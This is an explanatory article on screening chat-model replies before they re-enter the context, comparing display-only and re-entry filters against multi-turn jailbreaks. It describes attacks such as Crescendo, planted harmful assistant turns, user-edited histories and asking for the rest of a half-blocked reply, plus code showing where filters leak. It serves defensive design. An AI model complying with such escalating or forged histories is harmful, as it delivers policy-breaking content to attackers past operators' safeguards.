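# Screening a language model's replies before they re-enter its context, and what this does to multi-turn jailbreaks

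## How a model's replies become part of its next prompt

A chat model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a large language model trained to answer messages in a conversation. Companies that deploy chat models often add a filter, a separate program (frequently a smaller model) that checks each reply against a content policy and withholds replies that break it. Its obvious purpose is to keep harmful text from the user. But replies also become part of the model's input for its next answer, and a filter can keep harmful replies out of that input too. This second use matters mainly for jailbreaks that unfold over several messages.

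### A model call keeps no memory

The model retains nothing between replies. The University of Cambridge's *Keeping track of information*, a teaching page on programming with language models, describes each call as independent, so the programmer must carry forward anything the model will need. The model seems to remember a conversation because the application, the program between the user and the model, stores it and sends all of it again with each new message. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers who build on its Claude models, describes a default arrangement in which each request contains the full conversation and the developer adds every new reply to it before sending the next user message. OpenAI's *Conversation state* describes the same procedure for OpenAI's models.

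Every message in the list has a role: "user" for what the person wrote, "assistant" for what the model wrote, and "system" for the operator's instructions. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, part of the manual for a widely used library that runs open models, explains how the library turns the list into one long sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). Special tokens mark where the messages begin or end and who wrote them. For many models, the library then adds a marker that opens a new assistant message, and the model continues from there. Without that marker, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

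The assistant role is only a label on text that the model may not have written. Anthropic tells developers that they can write earlier assistant messages themselves, and any filter that changes the history relies on being able to do this.

Providers can also store the conversation on their own servers, so that the application sends only what is new. OpenAI offers this, and Anthropic added a trial version, called message threads, on 2 November 2026, according to its *Claude Platform release notes* (2026). The model still processes the old text, and when a developer chains replies together in this way, OpenAI bills all the earlier input again as input. A filter then has to correct the provider's copy of the conversation instead of the application's.

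The context window is all the text a model reads when it produces its next reply. Anthropic's *Context windows* includes in this the system prompt, every message, the descriptions of any tools, the results those tools return, and the new reply as the model writes it. The window holds up to a million tokens on the newer Claude models, so an early reply can stay in it through a very long conversation. The most important part for filtering is the conversation history, which consists of the stored user messages and model replies that the application puts into the window on each turn.

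Re-entry occurs when a model's earlier output returns to its context window. The output usually returns word for word in the conversation history, but it can also return as a summary, an entry in a memory file or a quotation. For instance, Anthropic offers a service that condenses the early part of a long conversation, so the context then contains a paraphrase of the model's early replies.

### Three turns of a harmless conversation

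Suppose a user asks for a simple winter soup for four people. The model suggests leek and potato soup made with six potatoes. The user asks how long the soup will keep, and the model answers three days in the fridge. Then the user asks how many potatoes the recipe would take for eight people.

| Turn | What the model reads | What the model adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The request for a soup | Leek and potato, with six potatoes |
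| 2 | The request for a soup; its own recipe; the question about keeping | Three days in the fridge |
| 3 | The request for a soup; its own recipe; the question about keeping; its own answer of three days; the question about eight people | Twelve potatoes |

The model gets the number six from its own first reply, since no user message contains it. If the application had stored "five potatoes" instead, the model would most likely answer ten at turn 3, because it has no other record to check the stored reply against. This would puzzle the user, who remembers reading six.

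The dependence is useful here, but it can also do damage. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a classifier model flagged faults carried over from earlier replies in 14.3% of GPT-5.2's turns. The study examined the quality of ordinary answers, not jailbreaks.

### The same thing in notation

Write u₁, u₂, … for the user's messages and r₁, r₂, … for the model's replies. The reply at turn t is then a draw from a probability distribution:

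rₜ ∼ p(reply | u₁, …, uₜ, r₁, …, rₜ₋₁)

The sign ∼ means "is drawn from", and the bar means "given". The model assigns probabilities to possible next tokens, and the software picks one token at a time, so the same history can lead to different replies. The reply also depends on the system prompt, which the formula leaves out because it usually stays the same throughout the conversation.

The conditions fall into two groups: what the user wrote (u₁ to uₜ) and what the model wrote before (r₁ to rₜ₋₁). A filter that keeps blocked replies out of the history changes the second group and nothing else in the formula. Let sᵢ stand for whatever the application stores at turn i. If the filter passes the reply, sᵢ is the reply itself; if the filter blocks it, sᵢ is a replacement, such as a short notice. The next reply now comes from

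p(reply | u₁, …, uₜ, s₁, …, sₜ₋₁)

Several limits on the filter follow from this line. All the user's messages stay in the prompt, including the one that drew out the blocked reply. The filter doesn't change the model's training, so the model keeps whatever it learned. At turn 1 the second group is empty, so the filter can't affect what the model writes. A filter that waits for complete replies also can't change how the opening of a reply shapes the rest of it.

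Blocking a reply can also change the user's later messages, because someone who sees a notice will probably write a different next message from someone who sees an answer. Any filter that shows a notice has this effect, whether or not it changes the conversation history.

### Jailbreaks over several turns

A jailbreak is an attempt to make a model produce content that its training or its operator's policy forbids. A multi-turn jailbreak uses a conversation of several messages to get content the model would refuse to produce if asked directly. As the conversation goes on, the prompt accumulates both the user's messages and the model's replies, and either could be responsible for the result. The user's messages may add up to a persuasive case, or the model's own earlier replies may make it more likely to comply.

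The second possibility is called a self-reinforcing dynamic, in which the model's earlier output makes later harmful output more likely, separately from any effect of the user's messages. In terms of the formula, such a dynamic exists if changing the r's while keeping every u the same changes how often harmful replies occur.

Two kinds of reply can feed this dynamic. For example, an operator might build a homework tutor on a chat model and forbid it to give complete solutions to set exercises. A full worked solution would then be an overtly harmful reply, meaning one that breaks the policy when read on its own. ("Harmful" in this field means "against the policy", whatever the policy is.) If the tutor instead agrees to go through the exercise line by line and supplies the first line, the operator would not object, but the tutor is now more likely to supply the second and third lines. This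 is a precursor reply, one that is acceptable on its own but makes a later harmful reply more likely. The distinction matters because what a filter can do depends mostly on whether it recognises the reply it is screening. An output-only classifier reads only the reply, while an exchange classifier also reads the conversation that led to it.

A filter's accuracy can be described by its recall, which is the share of policy-breaking replies it blocks, and its false positive rate, which is the share of acceptable replies it blocks. Suppose a model writes 1,000 replies, of which 20 break the policy, and the filter blocks 18 of those along with 10 of the 980 acceptable ones. Its recall is 90% and its false positive rate is about 1%, but more than a third of the 28 replies it blocked were acceptable, because acceptable replies are much more common. If the filter also removes blocked replies from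 the conversation history, each of these mistakes not only annoys the user but also deprives the model of text it may need for later answers, such as a recipe the user is asking about.

The attack success rate is the share of attempted jailbreaks that obtain the harmful content, for a stated judge and number of attempts. The judge is the person or program that decides whether an attempt worked, and a lenient judge will report a higher rate than a strict one on the same conversations. The number of attempts matters as much, because an attack that works one time in ten will succeed at least once in ten independent tries about 65% of the time. The same attack on the same model can therefore be reported as 10% or 65%. Attack success rate measures the model and its safeguards together over a whole conversation, whereas recall measures the filter on one reply at a time, so better recall doesn't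 guarantee a lower attack success rate.

### The same notice, two different histories

A display-only filter hides a blocked reply from the user but leaves the original in the history. A re-entry filter also keeps the blocked reply out of the history.

In the tutor example, a student asks for help with an equation, the model writes out the whole solution, and the filter blocks it. Under either design, the student sees "This reply is not available". The student then asks for only the last line.

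With a display-only filter, the model reads the student's first request, its own full solution and the new question. It can copy out the last line, "x = 4". The filter checks this reply too, but "x = 4" looks much less like a forbidden solution than the page of working did. With a re-entry filter, the model reads the first request, the notice and the new question, so it has no last line to copy. It might decline, ask what the student means, or solve the equation again without the blocked text, since the equation is still in the student's message.

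The two designs can be very similar in code. The examples that accompany Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* add a reply to the message list with a single instruction. A re-entry filter changes what that instruction stores, while a display-only filter changes only what goes to the screen. Developers can easily end up with one of these designs without choosing it. An early version of Strands Agents, a software kit for building applications on language models, overwrote the user's input in the history whenever Amazon's content filter intervened, so that the old question would not trigger the filter again. The kit could also overwrite the model's output, but that setting was off by default.

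In Anthropic's services, the way a reply is delivered can determine whether its text enters a model's context. Some Claude models run with classifiers that can stop a reply partway, and Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* instructs developers to discard the unfinished text. Developers can also have the service pass the request to a second model. If the application was streaming the reply (showing it as the model wrote it), the second model receives the unfinished text and continues from it. Otherwise, the second model starts without it.

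Elsewhere in its developer documentation, Anthropic requires developers to respond to a refusal during streaming by removing or rephrasing the turn that triggered it, or by clearing the history altogether, and warns that refusals will otherwise continue. This goes further than a re-entry filter because it changes the user's turns in the next prompt as well as the model's. If later replies are safer, the improvement therefore can't be attributed only to removing the model's reply.

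The filter's timing also matters. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, it announced that the model returns an error if an application edits an earlier message and then sends back reasoning the model produced on a later turn. An application avoids this error if it screens each reply before the next turn begins, because no later reasoning exists yet. If it removes a reply later, it must also deal with everything the model produced after that reply.

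Whether a filter stops harmful text from reaching the user is therefore a separate question from whether keeping that text out of the history makes the model's later replies safer. A display-only filter with high recall can hide most harmful text from the user, but it leaves that text in the history. Measuring the effect on later replies requires comparing a display-only filter with one that also keeps the text out of the history, using the same classifier and on-screen notice so that only the history differs.

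## Checking whether the model's own replies drive the jailbreak

A re-entry filter can make later replies safer only if the model's earlier replies, and not just the user's messages, help cause the jailbreak. Counting successful jailbreaks can't show whether they do, because the user and the model each respond to what the other wrote, so both sides escalate together. An experimenter has to change one side, keep the other fixed, and see how the model's next reply changes.

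### Ways to separate the replies from the user's messages

Suppose the homework tutor writes out a forbidden full solution after four exchanges, each made up of a user message and its reply. To find out whether the tutor's earlier replies contributed, an experimenter can alter the history and have the model answer the student's last message again.

Masking keeps the earlier replies in the prompt but stops the model from using them. Language models use earlier tokens through a mechanism called attention, which anyone running a model on their own machines can switch off for chosen tokens. Replacement swaps the replies for other text, such as the word "Acknowledged" or filler of the same length. Removal deletes whole exchanges. Relabelling keeps every word and changes only the roles, for instance by pasting the entire conversation into one user message.

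| Change to the history | What stays the same | What it means if harmful replies become rarer |
|---|---|---|
| Mask the replies | Every user message | The replies contributed |
| Replace the replies | Every user message | The replies contributed, or the replacement text discourages harmful answers |
| Remove whole exchanges | The final message and the remaining exchanges | Something in the removed exchanges contributed, possibly the user's text |
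| Relabel the replies | All the wording | The model gives extra weight to text marked as its own |

Replacing a reply comes closest to what a re-entry filter does, since the filter also stores something else in the reply's place. A short substitute shortens the prompt, which could affect the result by itself because models tend to make more mistakes with long prompts, whatever they contain. A good experiment therefore also tries filler as long as the original reply. A substitute that reads like a refusal may itself encourage further refusals.

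If replacing the model's replies makes no difference, a re-entry filter would work no better in that conversation than a display-only filter. Hiding a reply also stops an attacker from planning the next message around it. Experiments that keep the user's messages fixed don't measure this effect, so they understate the total influence of the replies, but they do measure the part that only a re-entry filter can remove.

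### Masking and relabelling in Llama 3

Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) ran the most direct test on jailbreaks in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*. They studied two versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that Meta released in 2024. One was the ordinary version, and the other had "circuit breakers", extra training that changes the model's internal state whenever it processes harmful text, so that an attempt at a harmful reply tends to break down into nonsense. The training tries to leave the internal state for acceptable text unchanged.

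The attack was Crescendo, which starts with harmless-looking questions and moves towards the forbidden content by referring to the model's own answers. The researchers used one language model to write the user's messages and another to judge the results, and ran 20 trials on each of ten forbidden tasks. The attack succeeded 64.2% of the time against the ordinary version and 54.2% against the version with circuit breakers. The developers of circuit breakers had reported an average success rate of only 3.8% for single-turn attacks that the training had not covered.

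The comparison is loose because the two groups used different attacks and judges, and the automated attacker could take up to ten turns and go back and try again up to ten times. Success against circuit breakers also varied from 7.1% on one task to 94.4% on another. (Some trials must be missing from the count, because 7.1% is not a possible result from 20 trials.) Even so, a defence that stopped nearly all the single-message attacks did poorly against multi-turn ones, and Bullwinkel's team wanted to know why.

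The researchers examined five successful jailbreak conversations. They conducted these by hand because the automated judge's verdicts did not always match their definition of success. They took the final harmful reply from each conversation and ran it unchanged through the model after different conversation histories. At each token of the reply, they recorded the model's internal state, a list of 4,096 numbers from one of its layers.

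A probe, a small classifier that takes a model's internal state as input, then labelled each of these states "harmful" or "benign". The researchers trained it on single-turn data: 2,400 prompts with harmful replies and 2,400 with acceptable ones. On single-turn tokens held back from training, it was right 99.7% of the time for the ordinary model and 99.9% for the one with circuit breakers. These figures probably overstate its accuracy, because the data appears to have been split randomly by token, so tokens from a single reply could be in both the training and test sets.

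The key measure is the share of the final reply's tokens that the probe labels harmful. The reply stays the same, so any change in this share must come from the text before it.

The share tended to fall as the researchers put back more of the conversation, starting from its end. The sharpest fall usually came when they added the exchange just before the last, though the firearms conversation, one of five, did not follow this pattern. The share for the same reply rose markedly when they replaced the whole history with a single blunt request for the forbidden content. They suggest that no message in a Crescendo conversation looks harmful by itself, so the model's internal state stays close to what it is for ordinary text, and the model keeps complying.

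Each added exchange contains both the user's text and the model's, so this trend can't show which one causes it. To find out, the researchers relabelled the replies and then masked them.

To relabel the model's earlier replies, the researchers put everything before the final reply into one user message, without the markers that identify assistant text. The probe's readings were nearly identical. When the researchers let the model write a new reply to this long message, it generally still produced the harmful content. The assistant label apparently gave text no special weight in these models. For someone building a filter, this suggests that a harmful reply could do as much damage when quoted in a user message as in its original place in the history.

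In some conversations, the share of tokens labelled harmful rose when masking stopped the final reply from drawing on the model's earlier ones. Those earlier replies had been pushing the internal state towards "benign", as one would expect from a self-reinforcing dynamic. In other conversations masking changed little, and Bullwinkel and colleagues suspect that the user's messages were mainly responsible. If that pattern holds more widely, a re-entry filter would help in some attacks and add almost nothing in others, even with perfect recall.

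Masking may also have missed part of the effect. The paper describes cutting the link between the earlier replies and the final one. If the model could still use the masked replies when processing the user's later messages, some of their content could have reached the final reply through those messages.

A larger problem is that the masking test did not measure whether the model would refuse. The harmful reply had already been written, so the model did not have to decide whether to write it. A higher share of "harmful" tokens might mean that the model would have refused, but the test did not check this. Bullwinkel and colleagues also acknowledge that the probe may respond to some other difference between its training data and a Crescendo conversation. It was trained on single exchanges, so a long history could change its readings for reasons unrelated to harm. Five conversations are also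 too few to show how often the model's own replies matter, especially since all of them used one attack and two versions of one small model.

### Experiments that change both sides at once

Other jailbreak experiments have measured compliance itself, but with a less precise intervention. Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, who introduced Crescendo in 2024, reported that Llama-2 70B complied 99.9% of the time after a full history and 17.3% of the time after they removed the first exchange. But removing an exchange removes the user's message as well as the model's reply. That message may have set up a topic or purpose that made the final request look ordinary. If so, a filter that removed only the reply would have left the important part in place.

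The same uncertainty affects a more recent experiment. In *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that compliance with an unchanged final request fell when they shuffled the history, shortened it or inserted a refusal. They mainly tested models from 2024, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3. Shuffling gives evidence about order because it keeps all the words, but it moves the user's words along with the model's. Only the inserted refusal is clearly a change to the model's side of the conversation.

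In *The Echo Chamber Multi-Turn LLM Jailbreak*, Alobaid, Jordà Roca and colleagues (2025) claim that their attack creates a self-reinforcing loop in which the model amplifies its own earlier text. However, they only compared the attack's success rate with those of other attacks and never masked, replaced or removed the model's replies, so they did not isolate the loop's effect. Better-written user messages could explain a higher success rate equally well.

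### What ordinary conversations add

Research on the quality of everyday answers has gone further in separating the effects of the model's replies from those of the user's messages. A program can check the answers to coding and arithmetic tasks, and the experiments don't require harmful text. The results concern mistakes rather than policy violations, but they show whether a model's replies affect what it writes later.

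Huang and colleagues, whose count of carried-over faults appears in the previous section, had four models answer messages from real conversations under five versions of the context:

- the full conversation;
- the user's messages, with a placeholder for each reply;
- the user's messages, with a one-sentence summary of each reply;
- only the exchange just before the current message;
- only the current message.

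GPT-5 then compared the answers written after each shortened context with those written after the full conversation. One-sentence summaries often led to better answers than the full replies did, and keeping only the preceding exchange was often enough. Placeholders lowered quality modestly but did not make the answers noticeably more likely to go off topic. Deleting everything made the answers much worse. So much text could be removed partly because 36.4% of the users' later messages made sense without anything before them.

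The placeholder condition is the closest to a re-entry filter, although it removes every reply and a filter removes only the blocked ones. The modest loss gives a rough idea of how much false positives might degrade ordinary use, but this average understates the effect on messages that depend on an earlier reply.

To see how errors spread, the researchers looked at turns where the model had carried over a fault from an earlier reply. In one example, a user asked for code that plotted data with one method and later asked for a different method, but the model kept a setting that suited only the first. Most often, the model kept the content or style of an earlier answer after the user had asked for something else. It also often repeated false facts and reused code incorrectly.

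The researchers took the 96 flagged turns in these three categories, replaced all the earlier replies with random encyclopaedia text of the same length, and had GPT-5.2 answer again. The faults disappeared in all 96, so prompt length can't explain them. But the filler contains no false claim about the user's novel for the model to repeat, which makes the result less surprising. The researchers also reran only the turns that had gone wrong, so the test can't show how many answers the filler would have made worse.

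In one of the new answers, GPT-5.2 apologized for the filler as though it had written it. This is only an anecdote, but it is in slight tension with the finding that the assistant label made no difference in Llama 3. In the main comparison, the earlier replies came from the original chats, not from the models under test, so Huang's team mostly measured the influence of text in the assistant's place, whoever wrote it. That is also the text a filter has to deal with.

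In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) directly varied the number of errors in the history. They gave models a list of words, each paired with a number. On every turn the user named a word, and the model had to add its number to a running total. The researchers wrote artificial histories in which a chosen fraction of the model's earlier answers were wrong. They scored a turn as correct if the model added properly to the total it already had, so inheriting a wrong total did not count as a new mistake.

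Accuracy at the hundredth turn fell somewhat even when the history contained no errors, which is the effect of length. It fell further as the fraction of planted errors rose. Sinha's team call this second effect self-conditioning and suggest that it occurs because models are trained to predict likely text, and another mistake is likely after a transcript full of mistakes. By the same reasoning, a model would be more likely to comply with a doubtful request after repeatedly complying with others in the transcript, but the experiment did not test that.

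Larger models were no less prone to self-conditioning. The planted errors did not affect models that reason at length before answering, as many current models do. But reasoning may not prevent all carry-over. Three of the four models that Huang and colleagues tested were open reasoning models, and removing earlier replies still improved accuracy on maths problems that the user revealed piece by piece. Rechecking a sum is also easier than noticing that an earlier reply has moved the conversation towards harmful content.

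The replay experiment in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) most cleanly separates the effect of the model's replies from that of the user's messages. Li, Li and colleagues took 2,973 completed conversations in which a user had revealed a task bit by bit. They replayed the same user messages, replaced every reply except the last with "Acknowledged", and had the model generate the last reply again. The five models included recent ones such as GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5.

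On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score rose slightly, from 0.550 to 0.577 (95% confidence interval for the gain, 0.013 to 0.041). Some types of task changed much more. Scores rose by 0.223 on tasks that required the model to call software functions and fell by 0.133 on programming tasks. One of the five models, DeepSeek V3.2, did clearly worse without its earlier replies. Among conversations scored as right or wrong, the replacement turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures.

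On a subset of 264 conversations, Li and colleagues also replaced the replies with filler of the same length. The gains were 0.069 with the short substitute and 0.068 with the long one, so the content of the replies must have mattered, not just their length. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar pattern. In its paired tests of 48 tasks per model, 34 cases succeeded only without the model's replies and 5 succeeded only with them.

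The replay team then replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. In 63.7% of these conversations, at least one replacement improved the final answer. But 57.6% of the replacements changed nothing, and about one in ten made the answer worse. A reply's distance from the end of the conversation barely predicted whether it mattered. Some of these effects are noise. When the team repeated 60 of the largest ones, 17 did not come out the same way in all three runs.

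A re-entry filter flags replies that break a policy, but those aren't necessarily the replies that most influence what comes later. A precursor reply could have more influence than an overtly harmful one.

These experiments leave little doubt that earlier replies can change later ones, including in models from 2026. The size of the effect in jailbreaks is much less clear. It might be smaller than the effect on arithmetic, because developers train models specifically to refuse harmful requests. It might also be larger than in ordinary conversations, because attackers persist with the conversations in which the model's replies are proving useful, and ordinary users don't select conversations this way. An average over ordinary conversations could therefore be too high or too low, so 0.027 is not a reliable estimate of what a re-entry filter achieves.

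### Whether the user's messages do the steering

The model's replies may only reflect the user's prompts, without driving the jailbreak themselves. The blunt-request test on Llama 3 somewhat supports this explanation, since the same harmful reply produced very different probe readings depending on how the user had asked for it.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) provide more support in *The Assistant Axis*, a study of "persona drift", in which a model gradually stops behaving like a standard assistant. They found a direction in the internal states of three open models that separates the usual assistant character from others such as poets and ghosts, and used it to measure how assistant-like the model was at each turn of long simulated conversations. The models stayed close to the assistant end when helping with code but drifted away in conversations about emotional troubles or the nature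 of AI.

The researchers tried to predict these positions from the user's messages alone. The latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in the next reply's position, but for only 10% of the variation in how far the model moved from its previous reply. If the effects of successive messages added up, this movement should have been easier to predict. A reply's position seems to depend much more on the user's latest message than on the previous reply's position.

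This is discouraging for a re-entry filter, which leaves the latest user message untouched. But the researchers did not include the model's previous reply among their predictors, so they can't say how much it would have improved the prediction. They also point out that each user message depends on the conversation so far. A message might predict the next reply well partly because it reflects the previous reply. A model can also drift away from the assistant character without being jailbroken.

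Lu and colleagues also had a model play one of 275 roles in its first reply, then asked it a harmful question. The further the first reply was from the assistant end, the more often the second was harmful, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. However, the instruction to play the role was still in the context when the model answered the question, so it could have influenced both replies. Removing the first reply while keeping the instruction would have shown how much the reply contributed.

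An experiment on attacks themselves also suggests that the user's messages play a large part. Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026), in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, resent some of each attack's user messages in a new conversation, where the model wrote new replies. On average, about half of the messages were enough to get equally far. Evidently, the original replies to the other messages did not have to be in the context. Those replies may still have helped the attacker decide what to write later, and the new replies could have helped drive the jailbreak in the same way as the originals. A filter could also screen the new replies.

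In the replay experiments on ordinary tasks, replacing the model's replies while keeping the user's messages sometimes changed the outcome, so steering by the user can't be the whole explanation there. For jailbreaks, the evidence that steering isn't the whole explanation is the masking result, which rests on some of five conversations and on a probe. Steering by the user and reinforcement by the model's replies can also occur together, and an attack that quotes the model's own words back to it would depend on both.

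### Whether more turns are only more attempts

A longer conversation also gives the attacker more attempts, which raises the chance that at least one succeeds, even if earlier turns have no effect on later ones. If each of n independent attempts succeeds with probability p, that chance is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

In the circuit-breaker figures, p is 3.8%, so 20 independent attempts would succeed at least once about 54% of the time, almost exactly the rate Bullwinkel's team found for Crescendo. Their automated attacker had up to ten turns and ten chances to go back, so 20 is a reasonable upper limit on its attempts. The match is partly luck, because repetition alone should have produced a rate below 54%. The early messages in a Crescendo conversation don't ask for the forbidden content, so there were fewer than 20 real attempts. The 3.8% is also an average over easy and hard requests, and repeating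 the hard ones would achieve less than the formula implies. Still, a large part of the gap between 3.8% and 54.2% could come from extra attempts, so the gap is weak evidence for any effect of the history.

Comparisons with equal budgets confirm that the number of attempts distorts published results. In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) gave five multi-turn attacks the same limits on turns and retries. The ranking changed substantially, and some attacks lost much of their advantage. *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2025) reports that searching over several turns beat searching over single messages only for some tasks and models, although the later turns always revealed some additional failures.

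Repetition can't explain a change in compliance when the final request and the number of attempts stay the same. Compliance changed in this way when Crescendo's inventors removed the first exchange, and again when Li, Zhang and their co-authors altered the history before a fixed request. The history matters in those cases, whether the user's messages or the model's replies are responsible.

If a model is equally likely to resist each attempt regardless of what came before, clearing blocked replies from the history doesn't help. Only the filter's recall on each new reply and a limit on the number of attempts can help in that case. An attacker can also start a new conversation at any time, with no history to clear.

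## Where to put the filter, and which copies of the output it must cover

A re-entry filter removes whatever a blocked reply would contribute to a jailbreak only if no copy of that reply reaches a later prompt. Applications tend to send one copy of a reply to the screen and another to the history, and more copies may end up in summaries or memory files. The filter has to run before the application makes any copy that the model will read.

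### The order of operations

The safe order is to generate the reply, hold it, classify it, and only then show and store the result:

```
history.add(user_message)
reply = generate(history)      # hold: nothing shown or stored yet
if classify(reply) == "block":
    reply = notice
show(reply)
history.add(reply)
```

The last two lines use the same variable, so the screen and the history always agree. In the next version, the application stores the reply as soon as it arrives:

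```
reply = generate(history)
history.add(reply)             # the original is now in the history
if classify(reply) == "block":
    reply = notice             # changes only what the user sees
show(reply)
```

This is a display-only filter. So is one that works on a copy:

```
reply = generate(history)
shown = copy(reply)
if classify(shown) == "block":
    shown = notice
show(shown)
history.add(reply)             # stores the original
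```

This mistake is harder to spot, because the application does classify the reply before storing it. Neither mistake is visible on the screen, but a developer can find both by setting the filter to block a harmless word such as "leek", asking for a soup recipe, and reading the next request the application sends to the model. If the recipe is in the request, the filter is display-only.

When an application leaves storage to the provider, the provider has normally saved the reply before the application's own filter reads it. If the filter rejects the reply, the application has to delete the saved copy or continue from the turn before it.

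Code that retries failed requests or runs in the background can also bypass the filter. Anthropic's fallback setting passes refused requests to a second model, and Anthropic similarly warns that a retry handler that omits the setting loses this protection on the requests most likely to need it. One way to prevent bypasses is to let only one function write to the history and to put the filter inside it.

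### Holding the reply or checking it as it streams

Holding a reply until it has been checked makes the user wait. NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's toolkit for adding filters to applications, by default generates and checks the entire reply before returning any of it. NVIDIA's *Working with Streaming Output* reports a test of 20 requests to GPT-4o in which the first token took an average of 3.68 seconds without streaming and 0.55 seconds with it. The longest waits were 7.4 and 0.9 seconds, respectively. The streaming setup showed each 200-token chunk before checking it, so the 0.55 seconds is the wait for unchecked text.

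OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking* describes the same choice for OpenAI's filtering library. The library holds output by default. With streaming, text that breaks the policy may appear briefly before the filter reacts.

A compromise is to hold each chunk of the reply until it has been checked. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes this as the default for streamed replies on Bedrock, Amazon's service for running language models. Developers can switch to an asynchronous mode, which shows each chunk immediately and checks it in the background. Smaller chunks reach the screen sooner but need more checks. According to AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026), the default interval between checks is 50 characters, so a 3,000-character reply would need about 60 checks.

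This example uses assumed numbers. A model produces its first token after 0.5 seconds and then writes 100 tokens a second, up to 600 tokens. Checking a whole reply takes 0.4 seconds, and checking a 100-token chunk takes 0.2 seconds while the model keeps writing. In a reply that breaks the policy, the forbidden passage starts at token 251, and the filter detects it when checking the third chunk.

| Design | First text on screen | Acceptable reply complete | Text already shown when the filter blocks |
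|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the whole reply | 6.9 s | 6.9 s | None |
| Hold each chunk | 1.7 s | 6.7 s | 200 tokens, none forbidden |
| Show each chunk, then check it | 0.5 s | 6.5 s | 320 tokens, 70 of them forbidden |

In the last row, the model finishes the third chunk at 3.5 seconds and the verdict arrives at 3.7 seconds, after another 20 tokens have appeared on the screen. Holding each chunk looks like the best trade-off here only because the example assumes that the filter can detect the passage from an unfinished reply.

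Judging a reply as it streams is harder than judging a finished one. *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) compared filters on six sets of labelled replies using F1, a score out of 100 that combines recall (the share of harmful replies a filter catches) with precision (the share of blocked replies that deserved blocking). A version of Qwen3Guard, an open family of filter models, scored 83.6 when it read whole replies. The streaming version of the same size scored 80.4, and the paper's own streaming filter, StreamGuard, scored 81.9.

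StreamGuard estimates from the opening of a reply how harmful the finished reply will be. For each opening in its training data, four language models wrote four continuations each, and another filter scored the 16 results for harm. StreamGuard learned to predict the average score. Suppose a homework tutor's reply opens with "Let's go through it line by line", and 12 of the 16 continuations contain the forbidden full solution. The target would be about 0.75, although the opening itself contains nothing forbidden.

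The largest version of StreamGuard flagged 92.6% of 813 harmful replies by the end of the first harmful sentence, flagged another 2.5% later, and missed 4.9%. A flag that counts as on time could still come after the user has read most of that sentence. In 91% of the replies, the first harmful sentence was also the first sentence of the reply, so the test provides little evidence about replies that begin acceptably and become harmful partway through.

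The late alarms can't protect the user from text already on the screen, but they can still protect the history if they come before the next model call. In a chat, that call happens only after the user has read the reply and typed something. An application can therefore stream the reply with quick checks, then run a slower, more accurate check on the complete text before storing it. In the timing example, the full check would finish at 6.9 seconds, while the user is still reading. If the next message arrives before the check finishes, the application has to wait for the result before calling the model.

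This makes even very late checks useful. Portkey's *Handle streaming output guardrails for client-side decisions* describes a gateway (a service that relays requests to models) that checks a streamed reply only once it is complete. The gateway blocks nothing itself. It sends the result to the application as one more piece of the stream. By then the user has seen the whole reply, but the application can still keep it out of the history.

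The application has to wait until the filter has checked the whole reply before storing it. In the asynchronous mode that Microsoft's *Content streaming* describes, a filter result can arrive up to about 1,000 characters after the offending text. In one of the sample streams, the message that marks the reply as finished comes before the last filter result, so an application that stores the reply on receiving that message would store it too early. The results include a number showing how far the check has got, and the application can wait for that number to reach the end of the text.

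### The unfinished reply

When a filter stops a streamed reply, part of it is already on the screen. Microsoft recommends that applications using the asynchronous mode redact that text, but by then the user may have read or copied it. The conversation history is easier to correct, because the application can store a notice in place of the partial reply.

When a filter stops a reply partway, the application should keep the fragment out of the conversation history, even if the fragment looks harmless. A filter like StreamGuard may stop a reply before anything forbidden appears, because the opening usually leads to forbidden content. If the application stores that opening, the model's next prompt contains a half-written answer, and the user only has to ask for the rest. The fragment is then a precursor reply, and a filter that rescreens it as a complete message may well pass it.

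Fragments can enter the history by accident. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* shows a refused reply that still contains its opening text. The refusal arrives as a successful response with a field that gives the reason for stopping, so code that appends the text without reading this field stores the fragment. Microsoft also uses such a field to show that the filter removed part of a reply. NeMo Guardrails puts an error message into the stream, and NVIDIA leaves developers to check for it.

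Some services keep the fragment on purpose. After a second Claude model has continued a streamed reply, Anthropic tells developers to keep the first model's text in later requests but drop its reasoning and any calls it made to the developer's own tools. AWS accepts a retry that includes the partial output as an assistant message. This gives the user an uninterrupted answer, but it keeps text that a re-entry filter would remove. Developers who don't want to keep the fragment can turn off streaming for these requests or send the second model only the original request.

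Length limits cause a similar problem. When a reply stops at the maximum length, Anthropic's sample code adds the unfinished text to the message list as an assistant message and prompts the model to continue. If the filter checks only the combined reply, the first part will already have re-entered the context window unscreened.

### Who holds the history

Storing replies correctly does little if someone can change the history before the model reads it. If a web page keeps the conversation in the user's browser and sends it back with every message, the user can rewrite any reply. Keeping the conversation on the operator's server prevents this. But the operator can still write assistant messages itself, so the provider that runs the model has no proof that its model wrote them or that its filter passed them.

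Attackers can exploit this gap. *CHASE*, by Hao, Li and colleagues, reports higher attack success rates than existing methods on models released by 2024 when the conversation history contained harmful replies transferred from another model.

The simplest remedy is for whoever runs the filter to store the conversation history too. They must then keep private conversations secure and delete them when the law or the user requires it. A provider that insists on this also stops developers from editing conversations for ordinary reasons, such as shortening them.

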